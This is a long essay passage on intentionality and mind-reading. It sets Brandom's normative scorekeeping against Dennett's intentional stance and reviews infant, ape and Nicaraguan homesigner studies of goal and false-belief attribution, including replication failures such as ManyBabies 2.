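In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom objects to theories like Dennett's on the grounds that adopting a stance is itself an intentional act. An attributor cannot treat a chess computer as wanting to win without having thoughts of her own. A theory that explains intentionality by stances must therefore also explain the attributor's intentionality. If it does so by having a second attributor take the stance towards her, then the second attributor's thoughts need explaining too. Brandom is asking how people come to have the thoughts they need to adopt the stance, which is a different question from Slors's about what they are doing when they adopt it.

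Dennett's later view stops this chain of attributors because it does not require anyone to actually adopt the stance. But it does not explain what makes one interpretation correct and another incorrect, which is what Brandom wants to explain.

His solution is a community whose members interpret one another, so their words and thoughts need no outside interpreter. Laurier (2001), in *Non-Conceptually Contentful Attitudes in Interpretation*, suggests that this changes what "original" and "derived" intentionality mean. A system has original intentionality if it can treat things as having content, and derived intentionality if it can't but others treat it as having content. On these definitions, a chess computer and a dog both have only derived intentionality.

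In Brandom's teaching notes, *Week 12 Notes* (2018), a theorist studying such a community starts by watching from outside, like an anthropologist. If its practices are close enough to her own, she can converse with its members. She is then a participant, and each of them is an interpreter like her. Fluent conversation is the test of whether she has understood them. By this test a language model is at least a candidate for understanding, though Brandom also asks that speakers be answerable for what they say.

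The test could make other people's thoughts depend too much on what we can say ourselves. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore imagine a three-year-old who hears his father talking about the analytic/synthetic distinction. The child can sensibly think that his father has beliefs about it that he himself doesn't understand and couldn't put into words. Fodor and Lepore are arguing against the theory that "John believes that it is raining" means that John is in the state that would normally cause the speaker to say that it is raining. On that theory, the child's thought contradicts itself, because no state would normally cause him to talk about the distinction. Brandom can allow the thought, since the child can ask questions and eventually learn. But he still has difficulty accounting for thoughts that no possible conversation would let us understand.

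### Regular behaviour and following a norm

*Brandom on the sources of normativity* defines a social norm as a rule that determines, implicitly or explicitly, whether an action is correct. Many regularities in behaviour involve no such rule. If everyone in an office drinks coffee at ten o'clock, a new colleague who drinks tea has done nothing wrong. But if she drives through a red light where everyone else stops, she has acted incorrectly. Her action breaks the regularity, but the norm still applies to her.

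Someone might try to define the norm as whatever people have regularly done. The trouble is that any stretch of past behaviour fits many different rules. Suppose a pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8. She may be following the rule 2n, where n is the place in the series. Her numbers also fit the rule

2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

because the added part is zero for the first four places. At the fifth place the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 10 + 24, or 34. If she writes 34, nothing in the earlier numbers shows that she has made a mistake. A longer record does not help, since one can construct a similar rule for a series of any length.

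Writing the rule down does not solve the problem either, because the pupil can still apply the written rule correctly or incorrectly. If a further rule determines which applications are correct, she has to apply that rule too. Lewis Carroll made the same point about logic in 1895. His tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but wants another premise added before he will accept the conclusion, and he can repeat this demand however many premises are added.

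Brandom concludes that some norms must be implicit in what people do. People treat a performance as correct or incorrect without first consulting a rule, as when a parent frowns at a child who has called a cat a dog. But they can treat a correct performance as incorrect. Laurier says that Brandom therefore has to explain correctness through what the community does while preserving the difference between being correct and being treated as correct, even by the whole community. Much of Brandom's book is an attempt to show that this difficult combination is possible.

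### Keeping score in a conversation

Brandom models this as a conversation in which each speaker keeps a record of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it. He calls this scorekeeping. For example, Maya and Tom are waiting for the number 21 bus at night. Maya says, "The last bus has gone." She is now committed to that claim and to whatever follows from it, such as that no 21 will come before morning. Tom adds the commitment to his record of her and, unless he has reason to doubt it, treats her as entitled to it. He could then repeat the claim to someone else at the stop and refer them to Maya if they questioned it.

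Instead he asks, "How do you know?" Maya is still committed to her claim, but her entitlement is in question until she gives a reason. "I saw it turn the corner," she says. If Tom thinks she is good at recognising buses, this is enough. But he saw the same bus, and he replies, "That was a 12." Tom now records Maya as committed to her claim but not entitled to it. She records him as committed to the claim that the bus was a 12, and she can ask him for his reasons.

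| Moment | Tom's record of Maya | Tom's own position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After her assertion | Committed, and entitled by default | Can take over the claim |
| After his question | Committed, entitlement in doubt | Waits |
| After he identifies the bus | Committed, not entitled | Does not accept the claim |

The content of Maya's assertion is its place in this network of consequences and reasons. An electronic sign at the stop might show the same words just as reliably, but it would not be committed to anything or have reasons to offer. Brandom distinguishes three relations between claims. Some inferences preserve commitment. Whoever holds that the last bus has gone is committed to there being no more buses that night. Others preserve only entitlement. A timetable with nothing after eleven entitles Maya to say at half past eleven that the last bus has gone, though the bus may be running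 late. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Incompatibility can then be used to define a kind of entailment, in which p entails q if everything incompatible with q is also incompatible with p. "The bus is scarlet" entails "the bus is red" because whatever rules out its being red also rules out its being scarlet.

Tom treats Maya as mistaken when he attributes a commitment to her that he does not accept himself. He can do this without the word "belief" or any theory of minds, which is how Brandom avoids Davidson's first step. Tom could still be wrong, since the bus might have been a 21 with a broken display. Neither speaker's record is the official one, and each speaker distinguishes, from his or her own position, what is so from what someone merely takes to be so. Critics have doubted that this gives an objective notion of truth. In *Facts,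 Norms, and Normative Facts*, Brandom calls Jürgen Habermas's scepticism on this point "understandable".

Goals are also commitments in this model. An intention is a commitment to act, and a preference is a commitment to treating certain practical reasoning as good. Someone who prefers to stay dry treats "walking will get me soaked" as a reason to wait for a bus. If having goals consists in commitments of this kind, a system can have goals only if it takes part in a practice in which others can hold it to its commitments, so behaviour organised around an outcome is not enough.

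Scorekeeping nevertheless differs from the prediction Dennett describes. If Tom says that he will return Maya's umbrella on Friday, her record shows what he ought to do. To predict that he will return it, she must also assume that he generally keeps his commitments. *Week 12 Notes* separates these two kinds of intentional explanation and says that prediction needs an extra assumption of rationality. Brandom may therefore be right about what it takes to hold someone responsible without having shown that an attributor who merely predicts behavior must also hold anyone responsible.

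### Animals and the evolution of reasons

Many animals behave as if they had beliefs, though they don't ask one another for reasons. Clark's nutcrackers bury pine seeds in thousands of places in late summer and later recover them, apparently by remembering where they are. Scrub jays store both food that spoils and food that keeps, so they must learn which is which and keep track of how long ago they hid each item. When a jay recovers food that is still fresh but leaves food that has spoiled, it is natural to say that the jay takes the food to be fresh or spoiled, because its behavior is more than a fixed response to a place or an object.

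Griffin (2018), in *Brandom and the brutes*, accepts Brandom's idea that content depends on inference but sees no good reason to restrict inference to speakers. An experienced hunter may track an animal expertly without being able to explain how, because giving reasons is a different skill from acting on them. Language makes many more inferences available, and a dog without them probably lacks many beliefs about rabbits. But Griffin doubts that the dog must be able to use words like "all" and "if" to have a belief about where the rabbit is. He adds that even assertion does not need sentences, since a child playing hide-and-seek can tell the seeker where to look by pointing to a friend's hiding place.

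Animals may even keep a kind of score. Griffin describes a study in which James Gould trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When they danced in the hive to advertise the food, no other bees set off for the lake. After the experimenters towed the platform to the far shore, the dancers recruited many others. Gould took this to mean that the bees in the hive knew where the lake was and did not believe there was food on it. In Brandom's terms, they registered the dancers' commitment but did not accept it. Griffin wisely does not rely on this interpretation, since later researchers have questioned the result. He has better evidence from social rank, since animals in many species keep track of who defers to whom without having language.

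Dennett responded to Brandom in *The Evolution of "Why?"* (2010), expressing admiration for much of his work and some of the same worries that Griffin has. As the title suggests, Dennett looks for the origin of reasons in evolution. He developed this account in a 2014 essay, which Rouse examines in detail in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*. On his account, cycles such as the tides and repeating chemical reactions existed before life. Membranes then protected some chemical cycles from disruption, and the systems that were better at persisting and reproducing became more common. From that point there were reasons why their parts had the shapes they did. A wing has its shape because that shape helps its owner to fly, even if nobody has ever thought so. On this view, reasons existed long before anyone could state one, and the human practice of asking why developed late.

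Selection can also explain some of what Brandom explains by appeal to a community. *Week 12 Notes* gives the example of a sieve that lets small marbles through. If all the small marbles are black and all the large ones white, sorting by colour would give the same result. The sieve still sorts by size, since a large black marble would not pass through. In the same way, selection can favour one of two properties that have always occurred together, and so provide a standard of success that a record of behaviour alone does not.

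Rouse agrees that organisms have purposes and can fail to achieve them, but he denies that their reasons have definite content. In one example, a prairie dog dives into its hole when the shadow of a child's kite passes over. Robert Cummins held that it had wrongly identified a predator. John Haugeland replied that one could equally well say that prairie dogs are easily spooked, in which case this one identified nothing. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for snakes, leopards and eagles, but a call may indicate the predator, the direction of the danger or the direction of safety. Rouse holds that nothing in the monkeys' way of life determines which of these a call means, and that only practices like human language can make such distinctions.

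This is the norm theorists' best answer, since it explains what animals lack even though they act flexibly. But it supports only a difference of degree between animals and people. Observers can narrow the range of interpretations by seeing what an animal does in new circumstances, as they have with the jays. People's beliefs are also somewhat indeterminate, as Dennett argued about Jones and the horse on another planet. If a little indeterminacy does not prevent Jones from having beliefs, Rouse needs to say how much would prevent a prairie dog from having them.

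Brandom's shorter answer is that he is describing only the most sophisticated kind of intentionality, which he calls "discursive". Griffin considers the word misleading. It seems to refer to creatures that can talk about their beliefs, but Brandom ends up applying it to all creatures that have beliefs, and the two sides dispute whether these are the same creatures.

### Whether norms presuppose thought

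Tom can hold Maya to her claim only if he already understands that she has made one. This looks like the circularity that Hutto and Satne tried to avoid with the idea of directedness without content. Brandom holds that practices are correct because of how people are disposed to treat one another's performances. *Reconstructing Intersubjective Norms* (2017) argues that this explanation is circular and also requires the community to be stable.

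Brandom replies that people can treat a performance as incorrect in practice without judging that it is incorrect. Laurier thinks that this practical attitude must still be about something. He proposes that it has a simpler, non-conceptual content, which animals and infants could also have. This would avoid the circle, because the simpler content would explain conceptual content without depending on it.

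Laurier accepts that a creature cannot treat others as making claims unless it can make claims itself, so only thinkers who have concepts can take this attitude. He sees nothing wrong with that, since the attitude is supposed to be part of having concepts. But if a creature can only acquire the attitude and the concepts together, the attitude does not explain how a creature without concepts could acquire any. Laurier also attributes a simpler kind of content to animals, which is more than Brandom usually allows them and may be all they need to track a rival or find buried seeds.

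Brandom does not try to reduce norms to anything else. Laurier reports in another paper that Brandom argues that even purely descriptive concepts presuppose normative ones, so philosophers have no reason to be suspicious of an explanation that starts with norms. If the argument works, Brandom can use norms to explain thought, but he still can't assume that norms existed before thought did. *Week 12 Notes* mentions that Kant, Hegel and John McDowell take all norms to involve conceptual thought. If they are right, Brandom's explanation of thought assumes that thought already exists.

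### Conditions for belief and the creatures that meet them

Even a successful argument from Davidson or Brandom would establish only a condition on belief, such as that believers must be able to recognise error or answer for their claims. It would not establish which creatures meet that condition. Davidson explicitly declined to decide whether dolphins, apes or human embryos are rational, or whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into existence.

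What people need in order to attribute a belief also differs from what a creature needs in order to have one, and Griffin accuses Brandom of repeatedly treating the two as the same. We need language to describe a jay's belief, but it doesn't follow that the jay needs language to have it, just as our needing language to describe the jay's digestion doesn't mean the jay needs language to digest. Brandom often says that social practices are sufficient to give states their content, and Griffin doesn't dispute this. But excluding animals requires the stronger claim that only social practices could do so.

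It is also too easy to win the argument by definition. Fodor and Lepore make this objection to Dennett, who sometimes writes as if a system of mostly false beliefs would not count as beliefs at all. Even if he is right about the word, a creature might still have "shmeliefs", which have the same effects and truth conditions as beliefs but fall outside the definition. The same objection applies to a social condition. If a jay cannot have beliefs because it has never given a reason, it may still have states that guide it to the right seeds and can be wrong about where the seeds are. Davidson and Brandom would reply that such states cannot have definite content, so nothing could be exactly like a belief and lack the social background. That is a substantive claim, which the meaning of the word "belief" does not settle.

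Brandom thinks it is a more or less empirical question whether we can interpret a creature well enough to converse with it. But treating it as committed and entitled goes further, because it means treating it as one of us, and he doubts that this is much like drawing a conclusion from evidence. He even asks whether it would be immoral to refuse to talk to someone we could talk to.

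## Experiments with infants and apes

Slors holds that people adopt the intentional stance by taking part in a practice of talking about beliefs and desires. If so, six-month-old babies and chimpanzees should be unable to predict what someone will do from what that person wants or thinks, because they have no words for wanting or believing. Psychologists have been testing this since the 1990s, mostly by recording where infants and apes look.

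To find out whether anyone attributes goals or beliefs without folk-psychological language, researchers have to test children well under two, or another species, because children learn this vocabulary early. Phillips (2002) notes that toddlers and preschoolers explain people's actions by what they "want", "think" and "know". Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reports that a group of 199 children aged 27 months could tell "know" from "think". Yet most children do not pass the standard spoken test of false belief until they are about four. In that test, they must say where someone will look for an object that was moved while she was away.

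### Measuring expectations by looking time

Infants usually look longer at new or unexpected events. In a habituation experiment, researchers repeat an event until the infant's looking time has dropped by a set amount. They then show her a test event that resembles the original but conflicts with the expectation under study, and another that looks different but fits the expectation. If she looks longer at the conflicting event, they infer that she had the expectation.

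This inference can go wrong because infants sometimes prefer what is familiar. The plan for *ManyBabies 5*, a large study of this problem, describes the causes of infants' visual preferences as poorly understood. The inference is safer with a control group that sees the same test events but has had no reason to form the expectation. A preference that both groups share must have some other cause.

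### The circle and the obstacle

In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues used this method with simple animations. One group of infants repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a block to reach a large circle. A control group saw the same jump with the block off to one side, where it was not in the way.

The experimenters then removed the block and showed both groups two test displays. In one, the small circle jumped as before, although there was now nothing to jump over. In the other, it went straight to the large circle. The straight path was new to all the infants, so any who had noticed only the movement should have looked longer at it. But the infants who had seen the block in the way looked longer at the familiar jump. The control group did not show this preference.

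The researchers concluded that the infants thought the small circle's goal was to reach the large circle and expected it to take the most efficient route. This is close to the last of Dennett's four steps, which is to predict that an agent will do whatever furthers its goals. The agent need not look like a person. Surian and Geraci, in *Where will the triangle look for it?* (2012), list earlier studies in which infants reasoned this way about a box and a shapeless furry object.

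Csibra and Gergely soon interpreted the result more modestly. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) opens with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." The first explains the crossing by its outcome, and the second by a state of the chicken's mind. Csibra and Gergely hypothesize that one-year-olds explain actions only by their outcomes, and that children later extend these explanations to mention minds. An explanation by outcome links an action, a goal and the physical layout of the scene, so an observer who knows two can work out the third.

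An observer who reasons like this skips Dennett's step of working out what the agent believes. She does not need this step for the circles, because nothing in the animation suggests that the small circle is mistaken about where the block is. But she could not predict an error, because she always reasons from the scene as it really is. If a goal is just an outcome that behaviour is organised to bring about, these infants attribute goals, though they do not yet do everything that Dennett's attributor does.

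### The reaching hand

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes a simpler experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998. Infants watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. The toys then swapped places. Infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached to the same place for the other toy than when she reached to the other place for the same toy. They seem to have paid more attention to which toy she was after than to the path of her arm.

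Woodward argues that the hand did more than draw attention to the bear, because infants respond differently when the action is ambiguous or when nothing suggests that the moving thing is alive or pursuing a goal. They do not show the same pattern when an inanimate object touches the bear just as often. The basic finding is among the firmest evidence in this field because many laboratories have repeated it.

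It is less clear how much experience infants need. In Woodward's original task, three-month-olds, who cannot yet pick things up, look equally long at both test events. Woo argues from newer experiments that infants this young can infer the goals of other people's reaches, though they have never reached for anything themselves. If so, infants do not need to learn what reaching is for by doing it. Adults have certainly been attending to them by that age, but have had little chance to teach them a practice of explaining behaviour.

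### False beliefs at fifteen months

To predict someone's mistake, an observer has to keep track of how things stand from that person's point of view. In a 2005 study of 56 fifteen-month-olds, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon tested whether infants can do this. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in a green box next to a yellow one. In the most important condition, the toy then moved to the yellow box while she could not see it. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached into the yellow box, where the toy was, than if she reached into the green box, where she had last seen it. When she had watched the toy move, they looked longer if she reached into the green box.

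The same year, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that the infants may have learned only a rule about behaviour, that people look for things where they last saw them. Someone could follow this rule without having any idea of belief, just as a driver can know that cars slow down after their brake lights come on without knowing anything about brakes.

The usual reply is that infants pass many kinds of test, and a sceptic would need a new rule to explain each one. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) explain infants' reasoning about goals, knowledge and false beliefs with the same two principles, that agents act efficiently and that they act consistently with their mental states. Their explanation is attractive because it covers so many findings, provided those findings are real.

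### Failures to replicate

Since about 2017, researchers have often failed to reproduce the false-belief results. Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished attempts in 2018 and found that failures and partial successes together outnumbered full successes, whatever the method. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave four kinds of test to 66 two-year-olds. Neither the results based on interaction with the child nor those based on anticipatory looking, which measures where a child looks before an agent acts, replicated. Two laboratories also failed to reproduce an influential anticipatory-looking study from 2007, although some of the original researchers took part.

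Some of these failures provide little evidence about belief. When Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues tried to repeat such a study (*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 2018), they did not find reliable anticipation even in the warm-up trials, in which the agent has no false belief and goes to its goal. If children do not look ahead at all, researchers cannot use their looks to infer what they expect a mistaken agent to do.

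In a study by Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017), 18-month-olds appeared to have no clear prediction about an agent with a false belief. The researchers suggest, as a compromise, that infants of this age may notice whether someone knows where a thing is without representing what she wrongly believes about it. This would explain why some tasks replicate better than others, since a child can pass certain false-belief tests merely by recognising that the agent is ignorant.

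Positive results have also continued to appear. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) found that toddlers judge a mistaken helper by what it was trying to do, even when its help fails. According to PsyPost's *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds*, infants adjusted their communication for a partner who was uninformed or mistaken about a relevant fact. It would be premature to conclude that infants know nothing about other people's beliefs, but the original experiments are weak evidence on their own because their results are some of the least secure in infant research.

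### The results of ManyBabies 2

Both defenders and critics of the early findings, including Baillargeon and Rakoczy, joined the ManyBabies 2 collaboration. They wanted to establish whether anticipatory looking could detect the simpler difference between knowledge and ignorance before using it to test false beliefs. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results, from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults in 47 laboratories.

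Participants watched an animated bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hid in a box at one of the two exits, then moved to the box at the other exit. In the knowledge condition the bear saw this move, and in the ignorance condition it did not. The bear then entered the tunnel, and for four seconds the researchers recorded which exit the participants watched. Participants who keep track of what the bear knows should look more at the exit where the mouse is hiding in the knowledge condition than in the ignorance condition.

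Adults spent about 58 per cent of their looking time on the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38 per cent when it did not. Toddlers showed the opposite pattern, at about 56 and 66 per cent. These percentages are calculated from estimates in Zimmer's dissertation, which reprints the manuscript. The toddlers' age made no clear difference, and those who had anticipated well in the warm-up trials did no better than the rest.

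The researchers call this pattern puzzling and can only guess at its cause. The film may have been too demanding for the toddlers. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults glanced back and forth between it and the bear more often when the bear was watching, whereas toddlers mostly followed the mouse. A child who never checks whether the bear is watching can't use what the bear saw, even if she understands seeing well. The timing also differed slightly between the knowledge and ignorance conditions, which may have affected what the toddlers remembered.

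The toddlers did anticipate the bear's goal in the warm-up trials, so the study supports goal attribution. It does not support the idea that toddlers readily track knowledge and ignorance, which Powell and colleagues had hoped to keep. The researchers had warned before collecting the data that a negative result would not show that toddlers lack this ability. The study did not test false belief. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of such projects in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. They conclude that some infant findings replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limits of the methods.

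### Apes that anticipate a mistake

Researchers can test adult apes as well as infants, because apes never learn to talk about beliefs as people do. Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed films to 40 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans while recording their eye movements. In one film, an attacker in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. The man leaves to fetch a stick, and the attacker runs away while he is gone. When the man returns, he should strike the haystack where he believes the attacker is hiding. Thirty of the apes looked at one of the haystacks as he approached, and 20 of these looked first at the one he was about to strike by mistake. In a second experiment, the man searched for a stolen object in two boxes, and 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either box looked first at the one where he believed the object was.

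Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as 17 to 5 about one time in sixty, so the second result is considerably stronger. The attacker or object was no longer in either hiding place, so the apes could not have been looking at its real location.

Cecilia Heyes objected that the apes might have been responding to colours and movements in the films, without thinking about the man. When Krupenye and colleagues replaced the characters with moving shapes, the apes no longer anticipated in the same way. This answers Heyes fairly well, but the apes could still have been using the behaviour rule that Perner and Ruffman proposed for infants, expecting the man to go where he last saw the attacker without attributing a belief to him.

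Kano and colleagues (2019) tried to rule this out in a study of 47 apes. They gave each ape experience with a new barrier that looked opaque from a distance. Up close, some apes found that they could see through it, and others couldn't. All the apes then watched the same film, in which an actor stood behind such a barrier while someone removed an object from its hiding place. Only the apes that had learned that the barrier was opaque anticipated that he would search where the object had been.

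Both groups of apes watched the same film, so the actor's behaviour cannot explain the difference between them. The apes must have used what they had learned from their own side of the barrier to work out what he could see. A sceptic can still say that they had learned a fact about the barrier, that it blocks lines of sight. But an ape that applies this fact to another individual and then predicts where he will search is doing much of what Dennett requires of an attributor.

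This is the best evidence that attributors need not be human. But it comes from anticipatory looking, the method that has proved unreliable with toddlers, and nobody has yet tested apes on the scale of ManyBabies 2.

### Bonobos that point for an ignorant partner

*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) reports an experiment that used pointing instead of looking, with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each bonobo watched one experimenter hide food under one of three cups while another, his partner, sat behind a barrier. In the knowledge trials the barrier had a window through which the partner also saw the food being hidden, and in the ignorance trials it had no window. After the barrier was removed, the partner waited for ten seconds, scanned the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. If the partner then found the food,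 the bonobo got it.

Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. The odds that they pointed were more than three times as high when the partner didn't know where the food was as when he did, and they also pointed sooner. In another test, Nyota pointed more with an ignorant partner present than with nobody there, which suggests that he was not just reaching for the food. Catherine Crockford, who has studied warning calls in wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three bonobos showed the effect. She called the work a valuable contribution but would have liked to see more animals tested.

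Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence their partner but doubt that the bonobos thought of him as ignorant. They compare the bonobos to a prisoner chained in a dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. When a stranger walks past, the prisoner will bang on the window and point to the key without any idea what the stranger knows. In the same way, a bonobo might point whenever it has no idea what its partner will do, and stay still when it can tell that he knows.

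The two explanations make different predictions. Someone who represents a partner as ignorant should expect him to look for information and be surprised if he picks the right one of fifty hiding places on his first try. Someone who represents nothing about the partner's mind should have no such expectations. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Reply to Royka and Santos*, say that the bonobos may have pointed because they expected the partner to search in the wrong place, but they agree that their experiment alone can't rule out the alternative, and they endorse the proposed tests.

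Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suggests an even simpler explanation. In the warm-up trials, the bonobos learned that a partner who had watched the hiding would produce the food whether they pointed or not. With an ignorant partner, they got food only about one time in three if they stayed still, so pointing improved their chances. Tauzin cites Dennett's 1978 warning that tests of this kind must be new to the animal, because otherwise it may be repeating whatever brought a reward before. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test itself, but that doesn't fully answer Tauzin, who is also concerned with what they had learned in the warm-up and in their previous dealings with people.

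The bonobos' contact with people weakens the result as evidence against Slors. Kanzi had famously learned to communicate with people using a board of symbols, and all three bonobos lived among humans at a research centre. If animals become participants in human practices by being trained and answered by people, these bonobos came closer to being participants than almost any other apes. A similar result from apes with little human contact would be stronger evidence against him.

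### Minimal theory of mind

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill offer an explanation between those based on behaviour rules and those based on full belief attribution. They argued in 2009 that people have two systems for tracking minds, a flexible but slow one that depends on language and general reasoning, and a fast but limited one that infants and some animals may share. They later used the term "minimal theory of mind" for the abilities that the limited system provides.

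It relies on a relation called registration. An agent encounters an object when it is in her field of view with nothing in the way, and she registers it at the last place where she encountered it. R(a, o) is the place where agent a registers object o. The observer needs one rule to predict what a will do: if a's goal is to get o, then a will go to R(a, o). When the object moves behind a's back, R(a, o) stays the same, so the rule correctly predicts that she will look in the wrong place. The attributor who watched the mouse and the cheese kept a similar record.

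Registration differs from belief because it relates an agent to an object and a place but leaves out how she thinks of the object. Suppose again that Jones is the Mad Strangler. Anna saw Jones go into the kitchen but does not know that he is the Strangler. An observer with only a minimal theory of mind can predict that Anna will look for Jones in the kitchen. The observer cannot understand why she walks in cheerfully while hiding from the Strangler, because that requires representing the two ways Anna thinks of the same man.

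The theory therefore predicts that creatures with only the limited system will handle others' mistakes about where an object is but not about what it is. In 2013 Jason Low and Joseph Watts reported this pattern in the first looks of children and adults who watched an actor misjudge the identity of an object that was a different colour on each side. Other researchers have reported that infants in their second year do understand some mistakes about identity. Both claims depend largely on the kinds of measures whose results have been hard to replicate, so neither should be given much weight yet. The prediction is still valuable because testing it could show that the theory is wrong.

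Even if registration explains an ape's success, the ape may still be adopting the intentional stance. A minimal theory of mind may be enough for that on Dennett's view, but it isn't on Slors's.

### Agency detection and the testability of Slors's claim

Slors can attribute all the positive results to agency detection. Beier and Carey (2013) studied how infants identify agents by noticing that one thing responds to another. Agency detection cannot explain the circle experiment, because both groups of infants saw the same circles make the same movements and so had much the same evidence of an agent. The groups differed in whether the agent they saw had a reason to jump. Woodward's infants likewise saw the same person reach in both test events, and Kano's apes all watched the same actor.

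Slors would therefore have to extend agency detection to cover an agent's goals and what it has been able to see. He and Dennett would then largely be using different names for the same ability. If he kept extending the term to cover whatever else apes and infants turned out to be able to do, his claim would be true by definition, and no experiment could count against it.

Slors could avoid this by saying beforehand what agency detection cannot achieve. An obvious candidate is anticipating mistakes about identity. He would then predict that no creature outside human practices can anticipate such a mistake, however well it does on tests with haystacks and boxes. An ape raised by other apes could prove him wrong by passing a well-controlled test involving a mistake about identity.

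Until someone runs that test, the existing results challenge some parts of his view more than others. The studies of circles and reaching hands are strong evidence against the idea that attributing goals requires folk-psychological language. They do not bear on his claim that only humans adopt the stance, because every infant in them was human and had been in human care from birth. The ape studies do bear on that claim, and Kano's barrier experiment is hard to reconcile with it unless tracking what another can see does not count as adopting the stance.

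## Comparisons of languages, cultures and ways of presenting machines

The infants in the experiments on goals and false beliefs were growing up among adults who talk about what people think and want. Some deaf people in Nicaragua have reached adulthood without learning any established language. They have lived with other people for decades without a shared vocabulary for beliefs, so studying them is a good way to test Slors's idea that people learn the intentional stance by joining in talk about beliefs and desires. If he is right, they should find it hard to predict what someone with a false belief will do.

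### Deaf signers in Nicaragua

Nicaraguan Sign Language began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when a centre for special education in Managua expanded and brought many deaf children together. They had no sign language to copy, so they created one among themselves. Later pupils learned it from them and made it richer.

Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, followed adult and adolescent signers over two years. According to Scientific American, their test involved very little language. The signers looked at pictures in which two boys put a toy under a bed, then one boy leaves and the other moves the toy. To complete the story, the signers had to work out where the boy who left would look for it. Adults who had learned the early form of their sign language as children used few signs for mental states and showed no understanding of false belief. Users of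 the later form, which has signs for "know" and "think", did better.

During those two years, some signers' language developed, and so did their understanding of false belief. This change is better evidence than the original gap, because people who grew up at different times differ in many ways besides language. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning a language drives the development of a mature theory of mind, beyond the effect of social experience. But people usually learn new signs by talking to more people about more things, so the effect of vocabulary is hard to separate from the effect of conversation.

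Other deaf Nicaraguans never joined the signing community. They communicate with their hearing families through gestures they invented themselves, known as homesign. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35, who had spent an average of six months in school. For comparison, they also tested six of the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language and eight hearing Spanish speakers with almost no schooling.

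In the easiest task, the experimenter put two pictures back to back, so that the participant might see a cat while the experimenter saw a cap. Everyone could tell what the experimenter saw. The homesigners also did as well as the comparison groups at working out how an object looked from someone else's seat, and at remembering what a photograph showed after the scene had changed. They did worse than both groups on the false-belief tasks, although some people in those groups also failed.

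Four people are a very small sample. However, *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports the same pattern in adult homesigners with more than 25 years of life experience. The homesigners lacked both a shared language and much education, and Gagne and Coppola leave open which of these explains their difficulty. Lack of schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the hearing participants had no more schooling and still did better.

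These results support part of Slors's view. Homesigners get on easily with family, neighbours and strangers, and clearly take part in human life. Yet they did not pass the false-belief tasks, so sharing a language seems to contribute something more. The results also show that people can do a lot without a shared language. A homesigner who knows that the experimenter sees a cap is doing more than detecting an agent. The tasks did not test whether homesigners attribute goals, though it would be surprising if they couldn't.

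These adults' failure is surprising because apes and at least some infants seem to pass tests based on where they look. Those tests may detect only a simpler ability, such as registration, which homesigners also have. Alternatively, homesigners may anticipate mistakes but be unable to use this knowledge when they have to give a deliberate answer. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by recording where homesigners look as they watch films like those shown to the apes.

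Research on deaf children elsewhere mostly agrees with the Nicaraguan results. Deaf children with hearing parents often learn language several years late. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes studies in which these children were late to understand false belief, even when the tasks used as few words as possible. The evidence about adults is less consistent. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, a review, describes a study in which deaf young adults did worse than hearing ones on advanced tests, such as understanding a double bluff. However, the more skilled signers did not score higher than the other deaf participants. The tests were probably in writing, which may have put some deaf participants at a disadvantage.

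A false-belief task also measures only one part of understanding other people. The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* makes this point about autism, which affects far more of social understanding than these tasks can detect. The Nicaraguan results likewise don't show that the homesigners are unaware of other people's minds.

### Learning to read minds and learning to read words

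If people need language to understand false beliefs, perhaps other people teach them to do it. Heyes and Frith (2014), in *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, compare working out what others think with reading print. Both skills involve recovering meaning from signs, and both use dedicated brain areas. Both also vary between cultures around a common core, and inherited disorders can impair either of them. Reading is too recent an invention for natural selection to have produced a brain area for it, so a dedicated brain area does not show that a skill is innate.

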